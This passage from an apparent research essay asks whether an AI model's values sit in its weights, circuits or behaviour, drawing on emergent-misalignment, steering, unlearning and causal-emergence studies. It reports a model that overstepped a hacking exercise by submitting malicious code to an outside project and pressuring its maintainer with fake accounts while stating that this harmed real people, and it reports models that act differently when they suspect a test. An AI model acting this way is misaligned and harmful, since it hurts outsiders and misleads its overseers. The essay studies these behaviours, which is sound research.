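Steering models towards the Assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character, while steering them away made them more likely to take on other identities. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code, but drifted away from it when users shared emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position on the axis after one reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers in the next. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis does not capture everything. Preventing activations from falling below a typical value on the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in two models without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

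The weights were the same throughout, so the axis describes something that is not visible in a list of weights. But a model's position on the axis is hardly a value, because it is a passing state that changes from message to message. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, and the model's previous position mattered less. The model does have a lasting tendency to answer ordinary requests from the Assistant end of the axis, which depends on how the whole network responds to its input.

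### A shared direction for broad misalignment

Many different datasets can cause emergent misalignment, which makes it a good test of whether different weight changes converge on one representation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

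The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It rose even when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although models trained on that mixture scored zero for misalignment. Either the feature detected a disposition that the behavioural test missed, or the bad examples raised its activity without creating such a disposition. Misalignment did appear once the share of bad examples was larger, which favours the first reading. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control in four open-weight models, where steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

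Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen2.5 model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked the *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by their contribution to the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

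| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned copy to another, the donor's heads reproduced on average 59 to 119 per cent of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. These results come from only nine prompts. They also cannot show that unrelated networks would converge in this way, because all three copies started from the same weights.

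The shared structure may exist before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the same text through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B twice, attributing it once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and extracted a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the extracted directions to the original model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers.

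Nadaf also blocked weight updates along the same directions, but misalignment stayed at 26.6 per cent, against 26.7 without the block. Editing the directions out of the finished weights also failed. The edited model was as easy to push into misalignment as before, and about 97 per cent of the structure re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared. This is roughly what the circuits view predicts, because the directions mattered in the activations and hardly at all in the weights. However, the weight edits barely touched the directions that fine-tuning uses, so a better-aimed edit might succeed. Removing the directions during training also eliminated the bad advice itself, which suggests that the model lost more than the broad tendency. Removing them from an already misaligned model cut its misalignment by only 36 per cent.

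*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) studies honesty, which is closer to a value. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering the fine-tuned model along the original model's honesty direction raised the honesty score to 79.4 per cent and cut misalignment to 24.2 per cent. The direction therefore still worked after both the weights and the behaviour had changed. But a model can represent honesty without valuing it, just as a skilled liar needs a concept of honesty. The fine-tuned model seems to have kept the concept, but the concept has less influence on its answers. On the circuits view, then, a value must include the connections from a representation to the model's behaviour.

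### Where the directions diverge

The convergence depends on the kind of training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed that bad medical and financial advice produce similar misalignment directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in the Olmo model. The similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, whereas removing the code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found that the directions it extracted were largely domain-specific.

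Li and colleagues also question whether these models adopt a generally evil character. The closer a prompt was to the training data, as measured in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). Models they instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently.

Fine-tuning on insecure code may also make a model worse at telling characters apart, as well as shifting it towards one character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. The share of answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code. In a Qwen3 model, the activations for different characters also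 varied along fewer directions than before.

Broad misalignment may cover several conditions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates of it can differ greatly in which kinds they show. Datasets of bad advice seem to produce one of these conditions through a shared direction, and insecure code may produce another.

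### Broad and narrow tendencies under noise

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice usually learns something broader instead of only learning to give bad medical advice. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 bad medical answers, it gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned replies to about 40 per cent of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad advice to medicine. When they added enough good advice to prevent broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

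A penalty on changes elsewhere worked better. In simplified form, the team trained the model to minimize

loss on bad medical answers + *λ* × change on other subjects

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The second term measures how far the model's word probabilities on non-medical questions have moved from those of the original model (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The resulting narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned replies to the general questions. A weaker penalty could be deceptive. The model at first appeared to have no general misalignment, but it became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that it had learned.

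They then compared the general and narrow solutions in three forms, namely a single direction added to the activations and low-rank corrections of two sizes. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data. It also did so with a smaller change, since the narrow solution typically needed a larger norm (overall size) to perform at its best. To test stability, the team added noise:

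*x′* = √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *εy*

Here *x* is the learned change, *y* is noise perpendicular to it, and *ε* runs from 0 to 1. If *y* is as long as *x*, then *x′* is also that length, so the noise alters only the direction of the change. At *ε* = 0.6, for example, *x′* is 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*. At every noise level and in all three forms, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model also reverted to general misalignment.

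One possible reason is that the narrow solution has to recognize medical questions as well as answer them badly, so noise can disrupt it in two ways. The model may also have a particularly influential representation of general misalignment from pretraining. Even on medical questions, the general solution changed the model's word probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to search for alternatives and found no strong solution that was better aligned at a similar training loss.

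Values are broad by definition, so if broad tendencies are more robust than narrow ones, a network's values could survive perturbations that destroy its more specific habits. The experiment supports this only indirectly. It added noise to the learned change, left the rest of the network intact, and measured the damage by training loss. It did not test whether the noisy model still gave misaligned replies. The narrow solution was also trained toward a second aim, which may partly explain why it fitted the medical data less well.

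### Backup components

A tendency may not belong to one particular circuit, because other parts of a network sometimes take over when a circuit is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another compensated.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences that call for a person's name. Three of its attention heads mainly copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, later heads changed their contributions and partly restored the answer. Two heads that normally work against the copying accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation of this kind in many heads in later layers.

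These studies measured word prediction, not values. Joad and colleagues cite work on refusal by Prakash and colleagues, who found features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Backups like these make removal experiments harder to interpret, because a component can matter a great deal even if removing it changes little.

If a model still refuses after losing the circuit it normally uses to refuse, its tendency to refuse cannot be identical to that circuit, which is a problem for the circuits view. A defender of the view can reply that the tendency belongs to a larger structure that includes backup circuits. The defender then needs a reason, based on the model's internals, to count the main circuit and its backups as one structure, such as the shared features behind the 11 kinds of refusal. If the circuits have in common only that they produce refusals, the circuits view no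 longer differs from the behavioural view.

### Can a distributed representation be real?

Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate directions for safety in the weights, and they also looked for them in the activations. They compared the main directions of activity on mathematics problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. If safety had its own region, the directions for the two harmful sets should have overlapped most with each other. In some models, the directions for a harmful set overlapped more with those for the mathematics problems. They concluded that safe and unsafe processing share the same directions.

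A representation of safety could still exist, because the comparison covers only the directions along which activations vary most. Much of that variation probably reflects subject matter and grammar. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, all the differences between characters accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. A direction can contribute little to the total variation and still have a large effect on behaviour, so steering is a better test than overlap.

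A representation can also be real without having a region of its own. Inflation is spread over millions of prices, each of which has other causes too, but economists can measure it and central banks can act on it. Similarly, a tendency towards caution could be a pattern across many activations that also carry information about grammar and medicine.

If any pattern could count, however, this reply would make the circuits view impossible to refute. A reasonable standard is that researchers can recover the pattern from different data, that it predicts behaviour in new cases, and that altering it has a much larger effect than altering a random pattern of the same size. Even then, they may not have found the exact pattern the network uses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable. Successful steering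 can therefore show that a tendency depends on something in the activations without showing which of several directions represents it.

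## Values as patterns in behaviour

On the behavioural view, valuing honesty means being disposed to choose, speak and reason honestly, whatever produces the disposition. A network that still refuses after losing its usual refusal circuit has kept its tendency to refuse, whether or not the backup circuit counts as part of the old one. People already judge each other this way. They call a friend generous without examining her neurons, and would still do so if they learned that her brain was unusual.

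### Dispositions and interpretations

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats an attitude as a profile of dispositions that fits a stereotype well enough. A person who values honesty tends to tell the truth when a lie would be easier, to feel uneasy about deceiving others, and to treat deception as a reason against a plan. The fit can be partial, as in Schwitzgebel's example of a woman who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions to people suggest otherwise. On his view, a description of all her dispositions fully describes her attitude, and there is no hidden fact that would settle what she really believes.

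Schwitzgebel's profiles include feelings, which nobody can verify in a language model. A narrower dispositionalism counts only what a system is disposed to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that this version differs mainly in emphasis from *interpretationism*, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes rational sense in light of them.

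Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting what a system will do. We assume that the system is rational, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Chess players anticipate a program's moves this way without knowing its code. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict well this way is a believer in the full sense.

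That can sound as if beliefs and values were only useful fictions. Dennett answered the worry in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them one by one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests and declines half of them, so that a bare record of its choices takes 1,000 bits. Someone suggests that it declines whenever a third party would get hurt, and this rule predicts 95 per cent of the choices. Recording the exceptions then takes about

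1,000 × (−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 286 bits

plus whatever it takes to state the rule. The rule describes a real pattern despite its exceptions, while a rule that was right half the time would save nothing. *AI Wellbeing* reasons similarly about a software agent that ran on a language model and organized a Valentine's Day party. Without the goal of holding a party, little connects the agent's many conversations that day or explains why the party took shape.

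Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to ChatGPT. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their definition, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition does not mention the system's internal workings. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) likewise describes interpretationism as a view on which patterns in overall behaviour suffice. David Chalmers more cautiously says that a system has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system with beliefs and desires, and leaves open whether it also has real ones. Most questions about a model's values can be answered in terms of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, so researchers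 can study those questions without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

### Block's objection

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and replies by looking up the next line. It would talk exactly like an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own because it only retrieves what its programmers wrote. The programmers could also fill the machine with the replies of an honest person. If it would still not value honesty, then having a value requires more than behaving as if one has it.

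One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation is 1,000 words long and each word has only 50 sensible continuations, there are 50^1,000 possible conversations, or about 10^1,699, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real system that talks this well has to generate its replies from something far more compact than a list, so good behaviour is strong evidence of internal organization. This reply does not refute Block, though, because his argument is about what intelligence is, not which machines are possible.

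A better reply also counts how a system is disposed to behave when its internals are perturbed. Editing one entry in the lookup table changes one output, whereas moving a network's activations along one direction can change thousands of outputs together. The table and the network therefore have different dispositions, even if they agree on every conversation. But a defender of the behavioural view who gives this reply is now relying on internal organization, since that is what the perturbation reveals.

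The defender can also accept that the table has values in a thin sense. This is easier to accept for values than for understanding, since a legal code can favour tenants over landlords without understanding anything. If a company only wants to predict what customers will hear from an honest table, knowing its values in this thin sense seems to be enough.

For real language models, which are not lookup tables, the practical dispute is whether evidence from inside a model can outweigh evidence from its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They note that researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to their internals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this access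 is enough. Researchers often look for beliefs with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. One early probe worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones, so it was not detecting truth in general.

Even a probe without that fault might not distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. Philosophers separate the two by varying the circumstances, because acceptance depends on what is at stake and belief should not. The same problem arises for values. A direction for honesty could look the same in a model that values honesty and in one that is honest only when honesty has few drawbacks. To tell them apart, researchers have to test both models in situations where honesty has serious drawbacks.

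### Copying behaviour into new weights

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's circuits and learns only from the teacher's behaviour. This makes distillation a more severe perturbation than quantization or pruning, which leave most of the original network in place.

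Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied hidden abilities in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model itself and a model with random starting weights, to match the oracle's word probabilities on text in both languages. Both students came to behave almost exactly like the oracle.

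The team then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual learned it much faster than the oracle, while the student with fresh weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result.

In practice, developers have no oracle, so they use *unlearning*, a short course of training that suppresses an unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning quickly restored the suppressed ability. When they distilled the unlearned model into a network with random weights, the student copied the unlearned model's behaviour but relearned the ability substantially more slowly than that model did.

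They also tried a cheaper method that only partly destroys the old weights:

*θ′* = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

Here *θ* is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, *β* scales the noise, and *α* runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights left). The researchers then trained the damaged network to behave like the undamaged one. The larger *α* was, the more slowly the repaired network relearned the ability, and for Korean the relationship was roughly linear. The hidden ability seems to have faded as the old weights were removed, even though training kept restoring the visible behaviour.

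The fresh student is good evidence for the behavioural view, because the behaviour moved to a network that shared no weights with its teacher. The formerly bilingual student is evidence against a simple version of that view, because it matched the oracle's outputs but differed from it in what a little training would bring out. Random noise can also expose an ability that a model is concealing.

A defender of the behavioural view can reply that readiness to relearn is itself a disposition. A former smoker who would relapse after one cigarette differs from someone who has never smoked, even if neither smokes today. The reply is fair, but it brings that view close to the version of the weights view that counts a model's response to training among its values. It seems sensible to count a hidden tendency if ordinary events could bring it back, and to ignore it if only extensive retraining could.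 Customers routinely fine-tune open models, so a few hundred steps of training is an ordinary event for those models.

Lee and colleagues measured abilities, and suppressed preferences might behave differently. But subliminal learning gives some reason to expect the same pattern, since hidden preferences usually transfer poorly to student models with different starting weights.

### Whether there is a pattern to find

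The behavioural view needs models to behave coherently enough to have values at all. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented models with many choices between two outcomes and fitted a scale of utilities to the answers. Their formula gives the probability of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y*:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μ_y*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σ_y*²))

Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, and Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability. If a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, no set of utilities would fit its answers well. The utilities fitted the larger models' answers well, and coherence increased with scale.

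Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*, a study of whether models share the values of particular cultures. The models' answers varied widely with the format of the question, and agreement with a culture on some issues failed to predict agreement on others.

Both studies measured stated preferences, and both could be right. A model can rank outcomes consistently over thousands of paired choices but rank them differently when the question's format changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports shifts of this kind between tasks. Each ranking would be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but a ranking that holds in only one format is much narrower than a value.

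Smolin and Wilder devised a stricter test, although they applied it to beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, the prediction was

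logit Pr(*a* = yes) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and *α* and *β* describe how that decision depends on the belief. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 2, for example, a belief of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, gives odds of 16 to 1 that the model answers yes.

The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in one number, and the belief would then explain nothing. With the simple formula, *z* ranked the strongest models' held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A second number added no detectable accuracy. Weaker models were much less predictable and more affected by framing, so some of the incoherence in older studies may reflect the use of weaker models.

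Researchers could test values in the same way, by inferring how much weight a model gives to honesty from half of its choices and using that to predict the other half. They would have to decide whether the value belonged to the model in general or to one running conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so a belief may belong only to the conversation, but a value has to last longer than one conversation.

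### What models say and what they do

A model's answers and its actions can show different patterns. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

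In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the case without internet access. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The team edited this summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

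After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

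The weights were identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from the situation. An interpretationist would ask which ascription predicts the most. "It wants to finish the task and usually obeys a direct prohibition" fits Mythos 5's actions much better than "It cares about not harming strangers", which fits only its statements. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that it engaged in motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments, and every argument they classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

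Schwitzgebel's account fits this case better than a search for the model's true value does. Like the woman in his example, Mythos 5 has part of the profile of someone who cares about harm. Its answers count as part of that profile because giving advice is also conduct, and many people use models mainly for advice. But when a model acts on its own for hours, its actions deserve more weight than its answers.

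Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six did so in 8 per cent or fewer. The low rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and they may behave differently when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools were returning invented results, so its high rate is hard to interpret too.

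Stated intentions are still informative in some comparisons. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, models that chose more harmful options on a questionnaire also tended to give more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 15 models. Corrective training weakened this match. In models made misaligned by fine-tuning on false trivia, it lowered average harmful intent on the questionnaire from 0.92 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the harmfulness of their answers only from 0.71 to 0.43. Judged by the questionnaire alone, the repair would have looked nearly complete. The answer score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so it may overstate the gap between the two measures.

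### One broad value or many local habits

If training on a few situations changes behaviour in many others, a broad value describes the result better than a list of habits. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the benign counterpart of emergent misalignment. They began with a version of the small open model Mistral-7B that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training. It gave harmful responses to more than 90 per cent of test requests. They then fine-tuned copies on answers that another model had revised to fit one of four written constitutions. Three were based on consequentialist, duty-based and virtue ethics respectively, and the fourth made the model subordinate to human authority.

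Each copy learned from 500 examples about safety and 500 about ordinary helpfulness. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples were about either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful narrow model gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original.

The copies also picked up some of the moral theory behind their examples. The team asked them whether they would say each of 360 statements, such as one about always following moral rules regardless of the consequences. Narrowly trained consequentialist models agreed more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones, and duty-based models showed the opposite preference, a difference that a general tendency to be good would not explain.

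However, the spread was uneven. The virtue-ethics model was the safest of those trained on the full range of safety topics, but the consequentialist model was the safest of those trained only on harassment. The subordinate models showed their expected outlook less clearly, partly because one of them hedged so much. The study measured harmful responses and agreement with statements, so it does not show that a model with consequentialist opinions would act on them.

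*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) measured misbehaviour by older versions of Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A good score on one test can come from a broad change or from a habit that fits only that test, and distinguishing them requires testing the model in other situations.

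Training may only rarely change a model's behaviour broadly. In an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a practitioner's summary, not an experiment, but it comes from people who can examine the models closely. On the behavioural view, a trait that appears only in narrow contexts is a disposition rather than a value. A perturbation study that tests honesty only in requests for advice may therefore measure a habit of giving honest advice, which could survive or disappear independently of the model's other honest habits.

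## Causal emergence and the case for the higher level

When a cautious model declines a dangerous request, we could say that its caution made it decline, or that a particular pattern of activations did. Locating caution in the weights, a circuit or behaviour does not settle which description names the cause. Many people assume the detailed one does. The activations fix what the model does next, so "caution" looks like just a convenient summary of them. Defenders of causal emergence disagree, because they think causal relations between broad states can be stronger than those between detailed ones.

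The neuroscientist Erik Hoel introduced the theory of causal emergence with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel (2017) related it to the mathematics of communication and argued that a high-level model of a system can be more informative than a fully detailed one. In his examples, causal relations are stronger at the higher level even though the detailed states completely determine the high-level ones. He does not claim that higher levels are independent of lower ones.

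In research on language models, "emergence" usually refers to abilities that appear abruptly as models or their training data grow, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes. Research on causal emergence instead compares two descriptions of the same system at a fixed size.

### Effective information

The theory applies to systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. Hoel, in *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, gives the example of Snakes and Ladders, where the state is the square a piece stands on and a die decides the next one. Suppose an experimenter puts such a system into a randomly chosen state, with every state equally likely, and records which state follows. *Effective information* (EI) is the number of bits that the chosen state, the cause *C*, provides about the next state, the effect *E*:

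EI = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E*|*C*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*E*) is the uncertainty about the effect before we know the cause, and *H*(*E*|*C*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the cause. The experimenter sets the state instead of waiting for it to occur because correlation alone would not show that one state causes the other.

Noise lowers EI, because one cause can then have several effects. Overlap also lowers it, because different causes then have the same effect and the effect reveals less about which cause occurred. Hoel and his colleagues measure the absence of noise as *determinism* and the amount of overlap as *degeneracy*. For a system with *n* states,

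determinism = 1 − *H*(*E*|*C*) / log₂ *n*

degeneracy = 1 − *H*(*E*) / log₂ *n*

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single possible successor and 0 if every successor is always equally likely. Degeneracy is 0 if all effects are equally common and 1 if every state leads to the same one. Combining the formulas gives

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ *n*

Grouping states reduces *n*, which lowers EI, but it can also raise determinism or reduce degeneracy. In the original theory, causal emergence occurs when those gains outweigh the loss, so that EI is higher for the groups than for the detailed states.

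### Eight states and two groups

Consider a system with eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads back to itself. If the experimenter picks each state with probability 1/8, the next state is 1 seven times in eight and 8 the rest of the time. There is no noise, so *H*(*E*|*C*) is zero and

EI = 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

Determinism is 1 and degeneracy about 0.82, and (1 − 0.82) × log₂ 8 also gives 0.54.

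A coarser description groups states 1 to 7 as A and treats state 8 as group B. Each group always leads to itself. If the experimenter picks each group with probability 1/2, both effects are equally common, so degeneracy falls to zero and EI is 1 bit, almost twice that of the detailed description.

Noise can produce the same gain. Suppose each of states 1 to 7 leads to one of those seven at random, while state 8 still leads to itself. All eight effects are equally common, so degeneracy is zero, but determinism is only 0.18. EI is again 0.54 bits for the detailed states and 1 bit for the two groups. Grouping removes the noise because it no longer matters which of the seven comes next.

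Hoel compares this to error correction. A person on a bad telephone line says "alpha" and "bravo" instead of "A" and "B" because a listener can recognize the word even when some of its sounds are lost. Similarly, many detailed states can realize the same broad state, so a disturbance that replaces one of them with another need not change what happens at the higher level.

### Aaronson's objection

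In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the deterministic version of this example to argue that the gain is an artefact. He pointed out that the two calculations use incompatible probabilities. If each detailed state has probability 1/8, then group A, which contains seven of them, has probability 7/8, but the calculation for the groups uses 1/2. With the probabilities implied by the detailed states, 7/8 and 1/8, the groups also yield 0.54 bits.

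We can also run the comparison in the other direction. If we give state 8 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/14, each group has probability 1/2 and the detailed states yield 1 bit.

| Probabilities | Information from the detailed state | Information from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 for every state (7/8 for A, 1/8 for B) | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/14 for each of states 1 to 7, 1/2 for state 8 (1/2 for A, 1/2 for B) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

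The two levels agree within each row. The apparent gain comes from comparing the detailed state in the first row with the group in the second row.

The objection is based on a theorem called the data processing inequality. If *Z* is computed from *X*, then *Z* cannot carry more information about *E* than *X* does. Anyone who knows the exact state can work out its group, but the group alone is not enough to recover the state.

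Hoel replied in the comments under the post that the theorem conflicts with neither his theory nor Claude Shannon's result that a good code lets people communicate reliably over a noisy channel. He treats a causal system as a channel that carries interventions, and grouped interventions as the code. His longer reply, *A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel, 2021), compares the equal probabilities to an A/B test, which shows each version of a web page to a similar number of people regardless of the versions' popularity. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) adds the example of a light switch. To find out what the switch does, we compare "up" with "down" without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that realize it.

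This is a good reason to test the groups equally often. But the same experimenter would also find 1 bit by describing the same test in terms of detailed states, as in the second row of the table. The comparison with codes leads to the same conclusion. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry under any choice of input probabilities, and a code helps a sender reach that capacity but cannot raise it. For the eight detailed states, the capacity is already 1 bit. The two groups are therefore useful for identifying which interventions make full use of the system, but they contain no causal information that the detailed description lacks.

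Aaronson read a five-page response from Hoel and kept his view. He accepts that high-level causes exist, such as an itch causing him to scratch his nose. He denies only that such causes are a problem for people who think physics determines everything.

Other critics questioned what it means to intervene on a group. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, show that interventions on Hoel's high-level variables can be significantly ambiguous. For example, a person can raise total cholesterol by raising either of two kinds of cholesterol, which have different effects on the heart. In the eight-state system the ambiguity is harmless, because all seven members of A do the same thing. It could matter a great deal for a value, because an instruction to "make the model more honest" leaves open which of many internal changes to make, and those changes may have different consequences. Eberhardt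 and Lee also found that the result can depend on whether variables are left out before or after states are grouped. A talk summary on SciVideos traces these problems to Hoel's averaging and to his equal probabilities, which come from outside the system.

The original method also searches for the grouping with the most effective information without checking how well the simplified model reproduces the system's dynamics. Later versions require the broad states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy, according to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026).

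### Sufficiency and necessity

Hoel has since acknowledged flaws in the original mathematics. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces EI with two simpler ideas that he and Renzo Comolatti had found in more than a dozen existing measures of causation. A cause *c* is *sufficient* for an effect *e* to the extent that *e* follows when *c* occurs. It is *necessary* to the extent that *e* would not have followed without *c*:

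sufficiency = *P*(*e*|*c*)

necessity = 1 − *P*(*e*|*C*, not *c*)

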